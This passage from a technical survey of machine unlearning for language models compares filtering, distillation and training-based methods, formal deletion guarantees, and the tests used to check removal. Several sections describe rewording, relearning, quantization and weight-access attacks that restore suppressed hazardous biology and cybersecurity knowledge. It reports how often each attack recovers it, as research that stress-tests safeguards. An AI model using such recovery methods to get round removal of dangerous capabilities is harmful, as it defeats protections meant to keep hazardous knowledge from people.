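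Both approaches need a decision before training, whereas distillation can start from a finished model. The developer makes that model unlearn the dangerous subject in the usual way, then trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the unlearned one, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) claims that this makes unlearning more robust. Because the student learns from the teacher's outputs, knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects those outputs is not passed directly to the student.

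Distillation takes much more compute than unlearning alone. For each token, training the student takes six operations per parameter, and a teacher of the same size needs two more to produce the output that the student imitates. Distilling on half as many tokens as the original training used therefore takes 67% as much compute as that training, and distilling on three-quarters as many takes the same amount. Distillation saves substantial compute over retraining only if the student can learn from far less data than the teacher did.

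The student also inherits the teacher's faults. If unlearning damaged the teacher's knowledge of ordinary biology, the student learns the damaged version. If some of the teacher's answers still contain dangerous facts, the student can learn those too.

### Leaving the weights alone

The quickest way to respond to a new request is to keep the model as it is and edit what it writes. Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, do this with a system called ALU. The operator supplies a list of names to forget, and four language-model agents handle each question in turn:

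1. The first agent answers normally.
2. The second checks the answer for direct or indirect references to anything on the list. If it finds one, it writes five edited versions that leave the reference out.
3. The third, which runs on GPT-4o, rates each version from 1 to 5 for how well it hides the target and how useful it remains.
4. The fourth averages the best ratings. If the average is at least 4, it combines the best versions into a final answer. Otherwise it declines to answer.

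In one example, the list includes Hermione Granger, and the question is how Viktor Krum enjoyed the Yule Ball in the Harry Potter books. Krum goes to the ball with Hermione, but ALU's answer leaves her out and adds that he chose to enjoy the event quietly. The answer protects the target but misrepresents what happened.

On TOFU's task of forgetting 20 authors, ALU reduced overlap with the forgotten answers to 0.05 while keeping overlap with the retained ones at 0.77, a better balance than any of the eight training-based methods in the comparison. For WMDP, Sanyal and Mandal changed the system so that whenever the second agent detected a target, another agent picked one of the four options at random. Llama 3 8B's biology score fell from 65% to 26%, close to guessing, and its MMLU score fell by only about a point. The low biology score shows that the detector recognised nearly all the questions,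 but it doesn't measure what the model knows.

ALU also held up fairly well against hostile prompts, but the test was small and scored leniently. It used only three questions for each kind of attack, and Sanyal and Mandal ran each question three times and kept the best score, whereas an attacker who repeats a question needs only one leak. They also claim to have found no leaks in any setting, though their experiment with a list of 1,000 names produced a few indirect references to the targets. With small models, ALU also withholds too much. Using a 3-billion-parameter Llama, it withheld information in seven of 100 questions unrelated to the list.

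Adding a name to the list takes no training, which makes ALU attractive when a developer has to act within hours. However, ALU adds computation to every query. An unrelated question needs at least two model calls, one to answer and one to check. If each edited version takes its own call, a question about one target needs between nine and 13 calls, depending on whether the third agent rates the versions together or separately. Every check must also include the whole list. If a name takes three tokens, a list of 1,000 names adds 3,000 tokens to each query.

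Sanyal and Mandal report that ALU takes 36 seconds with 200 targets and NPO takes 4,017 seconds, but they don't state how many queries the 36 seconds covers. If it covers one, ALU's total time passes NPO's at the 112th query. NPO's unlearning time is fixed once training ends, while ALU's grows with every query.

*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes earlier, while the model is generating its answer. A small classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns something in the forget set. If it does, GUARD finds the most similar answer in that set and extracts the key phrases, which it forbids the model to use. The model then generates its answer by beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once (seven in GUARD) and extends the most promising ones.

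At each step, GUARD discards any continuation that ends in a forbidden phrase or in a word with a very similar meaning. It ranks the rest by

cost = −log P(next token) + penalty

where the penalty grows with the similarity to a forbidden phrase. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives "civil" a probability of 90%, "teacher" 2% and "lawyer" 1%. If "civil" is forbidden, GUARD discards it. The other two have costs of 3.9 and 4.6 before any penalty, so "teacher" ranks first unless its penalty is at least 0.7 higher.

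One of the fictitious authors in TOFU has a father who is a civil engineer. When asked about the father's profession, the model with GUARD answered that he was unemployed. That is harmless for a fictitious person, and the retrained reference model also made up an answer. For a real person, a filter that replaces true facts with plausible false ones could do more harm than the original answer.

When Llama 2 7B had to forget two authors, GUARD's forget quality was 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the best competing method. Its overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.39, close to the retrained reference's 0.41. Forget quality fell to about 0.00002 with ten authors and 0.0000006 with 20, although the overlap stayed near 0.40. The larger tasks have more questions, so the forget-quality test can detect smaller differences, but values this low show that the filtered model is still easy to tell from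 the reference.

The utility scores didn't change, because a prompt that the classifier lets through gets the original model's answer. But Deng and colleagues trained the classifier on the benchmark's own questions, and it made no mistakes on them. On other prompts in the 20-author task, however, it missed 4% of adversarial prompts about forgotten authors and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary questions from other benchmarks. At a million ordinary queries a day, that would be about 3,300 wrongly flagged queries.

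GUARD's precision depends partly on how much computation the developer spends on each query:

- Searching for the matching answer with one small model took 0.1 milliseconds and found the right one for 91% of reworded questions in the 20-author task. A second model raised this to 96% but brought the time to 5.7 milliseconds.
- Keeping three partial answers instead of seven reduced forget quality from 0.40 to 0.16 on OPT-2.7B, an older open model. With only 40 questions in this test, the two scores are less different than they look.

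Deng and colleagues don't report the total time per query. The searches are quick, so most of the added computation probably comes from extending seven partial answers instead of one, which can take up to seven times as much arithmetic for a flagged prompt. Unflagged prompts don't require this extra arithmetic, but the classifier takes its input from OPT-2.7B, so a developer serving a different model would also need to run every query through OPT-2.7B.

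### Suppression and removal

ALU and GUARD suppress knowledge without removing it. They leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter and doesn't need to retrain it. Both methods are therefore useless against misuse of an open-weight model.

Sanyal and Mandal acknowledge that such methods leave the information in the base model, but argue that unlearning should mean preventing leaks, however a system does it. This is a reasonable standard for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, as long as the filter works and the company keeps the weights secure. It is less convincing when someone makes a legal request to erase their data. GUARD has to store the answers it blocks, so the company would still hold the information the person asked it to erase.

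The filter itself can also leave evidence. On MUSE's test for signs of past training, GUARD scored 109.6 on the news articles, about as far from the retrained reference as BLUR. Deng and colleagues list this as a limitation but caution that the test can be unreliable on news because the articles it compares come from different dates.

### What tuning and testing add

All these figures leave out the work of finding good settings and checking the result. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) shows how much this work can add. Its method, ATWU, tries to make removal more precise by identifying which words in a forget text carry the facts. For example, in a sentence about where an author was born, the model should forget the birthplace but keep the phrase "was born in", which it needs for ordinary English.

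ATWU gives each token a weight between 0 and 1. A token gets a high weight if the model can forget it without getting worse at predicting the retain set. The weights come from a single linear function of the model's activations, so at least in this case, making training more precise adds very little computation. Training alternates between updating the linear function and updating the model. On TOFU's 20-author task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ATWU scored 91.7 on a measure that subtracts the loss of retained knowledge from the amount forgotten, and RMU came second with 85.9.

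Measuring removal was more expensive than the removal itself. Yüce and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, judge the answers to reworded versions of each question, and they counted only the worst result. This catches models that have lost only the original wording of a fact. Because of the fees and computation involved, they ran each final evaluation only once, so there is no way to tell how much of ATWU's lead over RMU is due to chance.

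A search can't afford this test for every candidate. On TOFU, Yüce and colleagues tuned each method with a cheap substitute, which scores how readily the model reproduces the original answers and subtracts the score for forgotten ones from the score for retained ones. These are the four methods that did best on the substitute when they compared ways of weighting tokens on a 1-billion-parameter Llama:

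| Method | Cheap substitute | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| WGA | 0.696 | 41.5 |

FUNDIAL scores almost the same as ATWU on the substitute, but its judge score is less than half of ATWU's, which ranks it seventh of the eight methods compared. An automated system that relied on the substitute alone would have little basis for choosing between the two.

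Tuning can still be worth the computation it takes, because an older method with good settings can beat newer ones. Wang and colleagues found this with gradient ascent, and Yüce and colleagues later found it with RMU on TOFU when they tuned every method properly.

The 20-author task has 400 questions about forgotten authors. If each is asked in ten wordings, testing one model means judging 4,000 answers, and testing all 65 candidates in a search like EvoMU's means judging 260,000. Screening candidates with the substitute and sending only the best few to the judge would reduce that number. The judge would still expose a method like FUNDIAL before anyone deployed it, but a good candidate that the substitute ranked too low would never reach the judge.

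Attacks take even more computation. Running the seven-hour attack from the WMDP study once on each of 65 candidates would take more than 455 processor-hours, while EvoMU's whole search took 20 to 40. A developer could attack only the final candidates, but might find that none of them are resistant.

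## What can be proved about removal, and under which assumptions

A formal guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions about the model, the data and the training, rather than on which tests a developer has the resources to run.

### Exact and approximate guarantees

Let S be the training data and U the records to remove, which must be part of S. The unlearned model Mᵤ and the retrained reference Mᵣ are each one draw from a range of possible models. In symbols, unlearning is exact if, for every set W of possible models,

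Pr[Mᵤ ∈ W] = Pr[Mᵣ ∈ W]

Unlearning is exact if, for any property W, such as "gives Alice's address when asked", it is just as likely as retraining to produce a model with that property. Full retraining and sharded training are both exact.

The usual relaxation, (ε, δ)-unlearning, allows a limited difference in both directions:

Pr[Mᵤ ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Mᵣ ∈ W] + δ

Pr[Mᵣ ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Mᵤ ∈ W] + δ

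Here ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for rare failures. Suppose the retrained reference has some property 10% of the time. With δ at zero, the unlearned model could have it this often:

| ε | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 99.996% |

At ε = 10 the guarantee permits almost anything. It also doesn't ensure accuracy, which needs a separate requirement. The formal definition runs the unlearning algorithm on the retrained model too, with an empty deletion request, so that the algorithm can add noise to both models. An algorithm that ignored its input and always returned random parameters would therefore satisfy the definition.

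### How noise buys the guarantee

Suppose a model has one parameter, and removing Alice's record moves it from 0.50 to 0.52. Anyone who sees 0.50 can tell that her record was used. Now suppose the developer adds random noise of average size b from a Laplace distribution, which peaks in the middle and falls off exponentially on both sides. The possible values with and without her record then overlap, and the guarantee holds with ε = 0.02/b. The released parameter is off by 0.02 on average for ε = 1, and by 0.2 for ε = 0.1. Hiding ten such records that all push the parameter the same way requires ten times as much noise for the same ε.

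The developer can use differential privacy, which adds noise during the original training so that no small group of records has much effect on the distribution of possible models. The developer can then answer an unlearning request by returning the same model, but the noise has already reduced its accuracy.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, calculate how many records a developer can remove this way. For a model with d parameters trained on n records, with enough noise to hide any m of them, the expected extra loss on new data is, ignoring constants,

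1/√n + m√(d · ln(1/δ)) / (εn)

The 1/√n is the ordinary error of learning from a limited sample. The rest is the price of the noise. It shrinks as n grows, because each record then has less influence, and it grows with √d because every parameter needs its own noise. If the developer will accept an extra loss of α and the sampling error is negligible, the number of removable records is about

m ≈ nεα / √(d · ln(1/δ))

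Huang and Canonne call this number the deletion capacity. They prove that, in the worst case, no method of this kind can do better unless it stores side information, meaning anything besides the model, such as the training data. (They state the theorem for every method without side information, but their abstract claims it only for methods based on differential privacy, which is the safer reading.)

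With n = 1,000,000 records, ε = 1, α = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁶, nεα is 50,000 and ln(1/δ) is 13.8.

| Parameters (d) | √(d · ln(1/δ)) | Removable records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 1,345 |
| 10,000 | 372 | 135 |
| 1 million | 3,717 | 13 |
| 8 billion | 332,000 | 0.15 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, since they leave out the constants, and the proof of the upper limit assumes a δ well below 1/n. Still, a capacity of 0.15 means that noise strong enough to hide a single record would reduce accuracy by more than the developer is willing to accept. More data raises the capacity, and with a billion records the formula gives about a hundred for the 8-billion-parameter model.

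Language models violate several of these assumptions, though. The bound requires a convex loss, meaning one whose surface has a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so two training runs on the same data can end with very different weights. The bound also requires a limit on how steeply the loss can change, and records drawn independently from one source. Web text isn't independent because it is full of copies and quotations. Removing a person who appears on 300 pages would also use up 300 deletions.

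Without convexity, the developer loses the guarantee about accuracy but can keep the one about removal. Differentially private training limits each record's influence on any network by capping its gradient and adding noise. But a developer who trained a model without noise can't add this protection afterwards.

### Keeping all the data

A developer who stores the training data can do better. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, let the unlearning algorithm use all of it and ask how accurate the result can possibly be. They assume a loss shaped like a smooth bowl, which is stricter than convexity. Up to a factor that depends on the shape of the bowl, the lowest possible extra loss is

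1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

Retraining from scratch gives 1/n + (m/n)², so an approximate method could improve on it only through the exponential factor. Suppose a developer removes m = 10,000 of n = 1,000,000 records from a model with 10,000 parameters. The retraining penalty, (m/n)², is then 0.0001. At ε = 1, the best possible method lowers this penalty by 0.02%. Halving it would require an ε of about 3,500, which is too large to provide a meaningful guarantee. The corresponding bound for differential privacy is far too large to be useful because that method must prepare for every possible request in advance.

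The optimal algorithm shows why a guarantee with a large ε is so weak. When ε is small, the algorithm nearly always returns a point scattered around the retrained model. When ε is far larger than d, it nearly always returns a point close to the original model, which learned from the deleted records. The definition permits this because the algorithm also very occasionally returns a point in that area when it runs on data that never contained those records. Regehr and colleagues describe this as plausible deniability.

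For any meaningful ε, then, approximate unlearning can't be more accurate than retraining in this setting, so the reason to use it must be to save computation. The proven savings are modest. Continuing to train the old model on the retained data gives accuracy of the same form as retraining, but reduces computation by only a logarithmic factor. Regehr and colleagues also found an error in an earlier published analysis of this method's accuracy and supplied a corrected bound.

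They also prove that allowing a δ above zero doesn't help in this setting. It helps a lot with differential privacy, where Huang and Canonne's bound at 10,000 parameters allows about 135 removals with δ at one in a million, but only about five with δ at zero.

Huang and Canonne avoid storing the training data because it can leak, and the people who ask for deletion may be the ones who worry about leaks. Regehr and colleagues leave open what the best achievable accuracy is for non-convex losses and when storage or computation is limited. Both problems matter for language models.

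### Working from the forget set alone

Some methods, including plain gradient ascent, use only the trained model and the forget set. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that no such method can give both a strong guarantee and useful accuracy for every learning algorithm.

An unlearning program that has only the trained model and the deleted record can't always determine what retraining would produce. Suppose a clinic's model flags any patient whose blood reading is at least as high as the lowest reading among its known cases. One clinic has cases at 10, 20 and 30, and another has cases at 10, 50 and 60, so both models have a threshold of 10. At each clinic, the patient with the reading of 10 then asks for deletion. Retraining would move the first clinic's threshold to 20 and the second's to 50, but the program receives the same input from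 both clinics, so it can't determine which new threshold is correct.

Adding noise doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 1,000 different datasets produce the same model, but retraining without the deleted record would produce 1,000 well-separated models. The program has the same output distribution for all 1,000 datasets, so for at least one of them, its probability of producing a model near the correct one is at most 1 in 1,000. If the clinic with that dataset retrained, it would get a model near the correct one, say, 99% of the time. The ratio between the two probabilities is at least 990, so ε must be at least 6.9. The developer can reduce ε only by adding so much noise that even retrained models become inaccurate.

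Radić and colleagues find the same problem in medians and in support vector machines, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. In their version of the support vector machine, the possible retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no finite ε works for every dataset, even when only one record is removed.

Learners that memorize their data are an exception. If the model contains a full copy of the training set, the program can remove the deleted records from that copy and retrain. Exact removal may not require a full copy, however. A clinic that stores only the average and number of its readings can remove one reading exactly, because the new average can be calculated from those two numbers and the reading itself. Exact removal depends on whether the model and the forget set together determine the retrained model.

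Radić and colleagues also calculate how much information a model must store to support deletion. In one case they construct for the threshold learner, the ordinary model holds about 10 bits of information about its data, but would need about 1,000 bits to support up to 100 deletions with nearly exact results. In another case, which uses ridge regression (a standard way of fitting a linear model), the fitted coefficients are all zero and contain no information about the dataset, but the memory needed for deletion grows in proportion to the number of records.

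Large language models memorize a good deal of their training text, so they may already hold some of the information that deletion requires. Radić and colleagues leave open whether a program could use it, and don't calculate bounds for modern networks. Their result also doesn't cover methods that train on retained data. But for a language model, the retain set is often a small sample or a stand-in such as Wikipedia, and a stand-in isn't guaranteed to contain the required information.

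### Telling an unlearned model from a retrained one

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, propose a stricter standard, which they call computational unlearning. They borrow it from cryptography, where a cipher is secure if an attacker can't tell which of two messages it has encrypted. The definition is a game between an attacker and a developer:

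1. The attacker chooses a training set. The developer trains a model on it and gives the attacker a copy.
2. The attacker chooses the records to forget.
3. The developer makes one model by unlearning and another by retraining without those records, then shows the attacker both in random order.
4. The attacker guesses which is which.

The method passes if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. In a weaker version of the game, the attacker can only send inputs to the two models and see their outputs.

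Brimhall and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell models produced by four published unlearning methods from retrained ones, using ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One attack used the usual test for signs of past training, on which unlearned models often overshoot the retrained model's score. The other compared each candidate's predictions on the forget images with those of the original model, since an unlearned model tends to stay closer to the original than a retrained one does. The attacker guessed correctly more than 60% of the time for every size of forget set, and every time when the forget set was a whole class of images.

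One of the four methods, certified deep unlearning, comes with an (ε, δ)-style certificate. Brimhall and colleagues tested it at five noise levels, with 128 trials at each, and identified the unlearned model every time. They note that a noise level between those they tried might defeat this particular attack.

A method with a valid certificate can still fail the game, because the attacker has a copy of the original model. The (ε, δ) definition compares distributions of possible models and doesn't consider an attacker who can compare the unlearned model with the original. The simplest method based on differential privacy returns the original model unchanged, so anyone with a copy would recognise it at once. An attacker could easily have a copy of an open-weight model, since people keep old versions. The risk is lower for a company that never releases its weights, and Brimhall and colleagues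 suggest that a sufficiently tight certificate may be enough when the attacker lacks the original.

They also prove that an unlearning method with no randomness of its own can't pass if the original training was random, because the attacker can run the method on the original model and see which candidate matches. This rules out three of the four methods they tested, including the certified one.

Differential privacy can also supply the randomness when the model answers, by adding noise to each output. This passes the weaker version of the game, but only with enough noise to make the model useless. The same noisy model has to substitute for a retrained one after every possible deletion request, including one to delete all the data, so it can't do better than an untrained model. Brimhall and colleagues stress that they haven't shown the same loss of utility for noise added during training.

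A method can lose this game even if the data can't be recovered. For example, a model that answers in gibberish is easy to tell from a retrained one. The game is a good standard for someone who needs to hide that a deletion took place, but it is stricter than most safety teams need.

### DP2Unlearning

*DP2Unlearning* is an attempt to bring formal guarantees to language models. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, train the model in two steps so that they can return to a protected copy later:

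1. They train a base model under differential privacy and store it permanently.
2. They train a copy of the base model further on the raw data and deploy the result.
3. When a deletion request arrives, they discard the deployed model, go back to the base model and train it on the raw data without the deleted records.

The deleted records can then affect the new model only through the protected base. The two ways to protect it are to cap the gradients and add noise, or to replace the informative words in the training text, mainly noun phrases, with randomly chosen words of similar meaning. The program picks each replacement with probability proportional to exp(ε · similarity), where similarity is measured against the original word. For example, if the similarity is 1 for keeping "florist" and 0.6 for changing it to "gardener", the program keeps "florist" about 1.5 times as often as it picks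 "gardener" at ε = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at ε = 25.

They tested this on TOFU with Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. Protection hid the details well: after the protected training, Phi's overlap with the correct answers was 0.42, slightly below the 0.45 it had before seeing the data. Five passes over the raw data then raised it to nearly 1, whereas ordinary training took ten. These are the results for Llama 2 with word replacement at ε = 1, where each cell gives utility and then forget quality:

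| | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 1.00 |
| DP2Unlearning | 0.52 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 0.87 | 0.54 / 0.18 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.00 |
| Training on "I don't know" answers | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.00 |

DP2Unlearning comes much closer to the retrained reference than the other methods do, but it loses 0.03 to 0.07 in utility. Al Mahmud and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, so the older ones might have done better with tuning.

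Forgetting ten authors took 45 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for retraining. The initial training took 164 minutes instead of 100, so the developer recovers the extra time by the second forgetting request. Adding noise to the gradients took much longer than replacing words and was not feasible for Llama 2.

Using half the computation of retraining is a good result on a small dataset, but it would be a poor one for a full language model. The guarantee in these experiments covers only the 4,000 question-and-answer pairs added at the end, not the billions of words Llama 2 had already learned from. To cover those, a developer would have to do the original training under differential privacy, and if the same ratio held, every removal request would take half as much computation as training the model from scratch.

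The guarantee is also weaker than ε = 1 suggests. With noisy gradients, differential privacy protects one record at a time, and for a group of records ε grows in proportion to the group's size. Ten TOFU authors have 200 question-and-answer pairs, so an ε of 1 for each pair becomes 200 for the request. With word replacement, the privacy loss adds up over the replaced words. If ε = 1 applies to each word, a record with 20 replaced words has a total ε of 20. Al Mahmud and colleagues cite the inventors of differential privacy for the view that values above 10 are too weak.

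A good forget-quality score doesn't confirm that the guarantee is strong. With noisy gradients, Phi's results hardly changed as ε went from 0.5 to 100, although 0.5 gives a strong guarantee and 100 gives practically none. The developer therefore has to rely on the proof and on having set up the training correctly.

### Why the guarantees stop at identified data

Every definition in this section starts from U, a list of records in the training set. A developer who wants to remove an ability doesn't have such a list, and a keyword search can't produce one. Brimhall and colleagues point out that forgetting every text containing the word "weapon" wouldn't remove what a model knows about weapons.

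A guarantee for an incomplete list can even require the unlearned model to keep a dangerous ability. Suppose a developer removes every virology paper that a filter found, and a model retrained without those papers still answers a dangerous question correctly 60% of the time because it learned enough from other sources. Under a guarantee with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, the unlearned model must also answer correctly at least 55% of the time, because the guarantee limits how much it can differ from the retrained model.

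For capability removal, a tighter guarantee can therefore work against the safety team, which wants the model to fail on these questions even if the retrained reference would answer them correctly. To prove instead that the model never gives a dangerous answer, the team would have to define "dangerous answer" precisely and account for the model's behaviour on every possible prompt. None of the theorems above does either, so the team has to rely on tests.

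## How removal is tested, and what robust removal does to utility

The standard test of removal is to ask the model direct questions about the target and count the correct answers. A low count may mean that the knowledge is gone from the model's weights, or that it is still there and the model has only learned to answer incorrectly when a question is phrased a certain way.

Unlearning losses make the second outcome likely. They lower the probability of particular answers to particular prompts, and a small change to the model can do that without altering whatever stores the fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists earlier studies in which unlearned models still revealed the forgotten information when testers reworded or translated the questions.

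### Four families of test

Rewording tests check whether a model still gives a fact when the question is phrased differently. *GONE* (2026) builds these tests automatically. Its program takes facts from public databases, has the language model DeepSeek-V3 write several questions about each one, and keeps only the questions that the original model answers correctly. Unlearning uses only the direct questions. If the model then fails a direct question but answers its paraphrase, it still has the fact and has lost only its response to one wording.

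Indirect questions test for a fact by asking about something connected to it. To test whether a model still knows which country someone was born in, for example, a tester might ask for that country's capital. *GONE* includes questions that take two or three such steps. Indirect questions can show that the model still uses a fact in its reasoning even though it won't state it. Their results are harder to interpret, because the model may fail at an unrelated step or reach the right answer through facts that nobody asked it to forget.

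A relearning test measures whether further training restores the forgotten knowledge. The tester trains the unlearned model briefly on part of the forgotten material, or on something unrelated, then asks about forgotten material left out of that training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88%. But some of the improvement may come from the new training rather than from surviving knowledge. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore gives the same training to a model that learned only from the retained data. Only improvement beyond that model's is evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning.

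Compression tests store each weight with fewer digits, as companies often do to save memory. Suppose the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4, so compression cancels the change. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) says such tests can work because methods that try to preserve utility make changes smaller than the rounding step.

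The compression test takes little compute because it needs no special prompts and no training. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) applied it to its own method on MUSE. With 4-bit weights, the score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, but the score on the Harry Potter books fell from 30.9 to 25.5.

Testers can also examine the model's activations. *Open-MMUnlearning* trains a linear classifier to read the forgotten fact from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is still present, though the model may never use it in an answer.

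Any of these tests can raise a false alarm. Xu and colleagues recommend trying recovery attacks on strings the model never learned, because if an attack "recovers" one of those, the answer came from the attack and not from the model.

### Similar scores, very different recovery

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP with attacks and with "boundary" questions, which are harmless but close in subject to the hazardous ones. GPT-5.2, a commercial language model, sorted the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories per subject and wrote four harmless questions for each category, or 100 per subject. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones, because a proper review would have taken specialists too long.

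Diamant and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to two models and tried three attacks on each result. One attack uses the model's weights to search for text that brings the answers back. The other two only send prompts. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B in biology, where guessing gives 25:

| | Hazardous questions, asked directly | Hazardous questions, strongest attack | MMLU | Boundary questions |
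|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69 | – | 60 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 26 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 48 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO look equally thorough on the direct questions. Under attack, the SimNPO model regained about 79% of the score it had lost, while the RMU model regained 7%. OrthoGrad has the best combination of direct score and MMLU, so a search that used only those two measures would probably choose it, even though it was the easiest to reverse. Diamant and colleagues tuned the methods on those two measures, except for the models they took ready-made from earlier work.

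On Llama, nearly all the recovery in biology required access to the weights. Prompt-only attacks left the score at 25% or 26% for every method. On Zephyr, however, one prompt-only attack raised the score after unlearning with ELM from 27% to 54%.

The boundary questions revealed damage that MMLU did not. After RMU, Zephyr's MMLU score was only a point lower, but its boundary score in biology fell from 98% to 47%. The original models' near-perfect scores suggest that the boundary questions are much easier than the hazardous ones, although the prompt asked for PhD-level difficulty. This makes the drop more serious, because the models failed easy questions that they had answered correctly before unlearning.

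Some of this seemingly lost harmless knowledge was also only suppressed. After ELM, Zephyr answered 28% of the biology boundary questions correctly, but 93% when the prompt began with a few similar questions and their answers. Harmless examples like these also raised its score on the hazardous questions to 56%, slightly higher than any of the three attacks did. The "strongest attack" figure excludes such prompts, so it can understate what a user could recover.

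A model can also resist attack because unlearning has damaged it. After RMU was used to remove cybersecurity knowledge, Llama scored about 27% on cybersecurity under every attack, but its MMLU score was 23%, about what guessing would give. If a model is guessing at everything, an attack has no knowledge to recover. The settings may have caused this damage, because RMU did far less damage to the same model when Zhu and colleagues used it to remove biology knowledge.

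### When a model forgets the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests whether unlearning a person removes the facts about them or only the link between those facts and the person's name. Its questions never use the name. Each gives one fact from Wikipedia about "the subject" and asks which of several other facts is true of the same person. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and a similar generation, so that a pronoun or a date doesn't reveal the answer.

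Their main target was Elon Musk. They unlearned 300 question-and-answer pairs about him with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, then tested the models on nameless questions that the original had answered correctly. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Qwen3-8B | Overlap with forgotten answers, asked by name | Nameless questions answered correctly | Reasoning contains his name | Same test on related people |
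|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.31 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.27 | 58% | 94% | 77% |
| Gradient difference | 0.28 | 69% | 90% | 74% |
| NPO | 0.11 | 65% | 92% | 76% |

After NPO, the model reproduced far less of the forgotten answers when the question named the subject, but it still answered about two-thirds of the questions that omitted the name and nearly always identified the subject. Maharjan and Liu call this an "illusion of forgetting". The phrase fits NPO better than the other two methods, which hardly reduced overlap with the forgotten answers on direct questions. Those methods made the correct answers far less probable, but a tester reading the replies would have noticed that the unlearning was incomplete. Scores on related people also fell by about a quarter, so part of the drop on Musk reflects general damage to the model.

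Maharjan and Liu tested whether the model needed the name by taking 50 questions it had answered correctly and telling it not to mention the subject's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%, so the name helps, but the model could often connect the two facts without writing it.

In further tests with NPO, models named well-known people in over 74% of their reasoning traces. They never named little-known people, yet still correctly answered 60% to 90% of the questions about them that left out their names. A filter that searches the model's reasoning for a forbidden name would miss these cases. Some of the correct answers may be good guesses, though, because one fact about a minor actor can make another likely. There is no retrained model to compare against, so it is unclear how often this happens.

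On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on the questions about Musk that don't name him fell to between 35% and 40%, but accuracy on related people also fell, to between 37% and 52%, and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text. In these experiments, the hidden associations disappeared only when the model also lost much of its other ability.

### Making 14 methods harder to reverse

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, looked for a reason why relearning is so easy. They measured how far the correct word is from being the model's first choice:

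m = log p(correct word) − log p(most likely other word)

Suppose an unlearned model gives the correct word 4% probability and the leading alternative 6%. Its log-probability margin is −0.4, so a slight change would put the correct word first. A retrained reference model that gives the same words 0.5% and 60% has a margin of −4.8. Both models answer wrongly, but the first needs much less training to give the right answer.

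Yin and colleagues ran 14 published methods on TOFU's 20-author task with Llama models of three sizes. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the unlearned model's margin stayed above that of the retrained reference. In the other combination, the gradient difference method had ruined the model's general ability. They call this barrier the "margin cliff".

Their explanation starts from the way losses such as NPO weaken as the forgotten answer becomes less probable. The retain loss doesn't weaken in the same way, and because questions about forgotten and retained authors share many words, it holds the correct answer's probability up. The most likely other word can't have a probability above 1 − p, so

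m ≥ log(p / (1 − p))

If the retain loss keeps the right-hand side above the reference's margin, the model's margin must also stay above the reference's. Yin and colleagues confirmed this condition directly in 34 of the 42 combinations. More training with the same loss won't help, because training has already settled where the two pressures balance.

Their remedy, Margin Calibration, is a short extra round of training with another forget loss. For each word, the loss is

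(1/5) log(1 + exp(5(m − m_ref)))

where m_ref is the reference's margin. The slope of this loss is 0.99 when the model's margin is 1 above the reference's, 0.5 when they are equal, and 0.007 when it is 1 below. The pressure therefore continues even when the correct word is already improbable, and fades only once the margin has passed the reference's. A second term keeps the model's answers to general instructions close to the reference's.

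To test the result, Yin and colleagues trained each model on 20 of the forgotten question-and-answer pairs and measured how much its answers to other forgotten questions overlapped with the correct ones. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, Margin Calibration reduced the average overlap after this attack from 0.41 to 0.18, and the overlap was lower for all 14 of the original methods. An attacker who knew about the defence and trained directly against it did no better.

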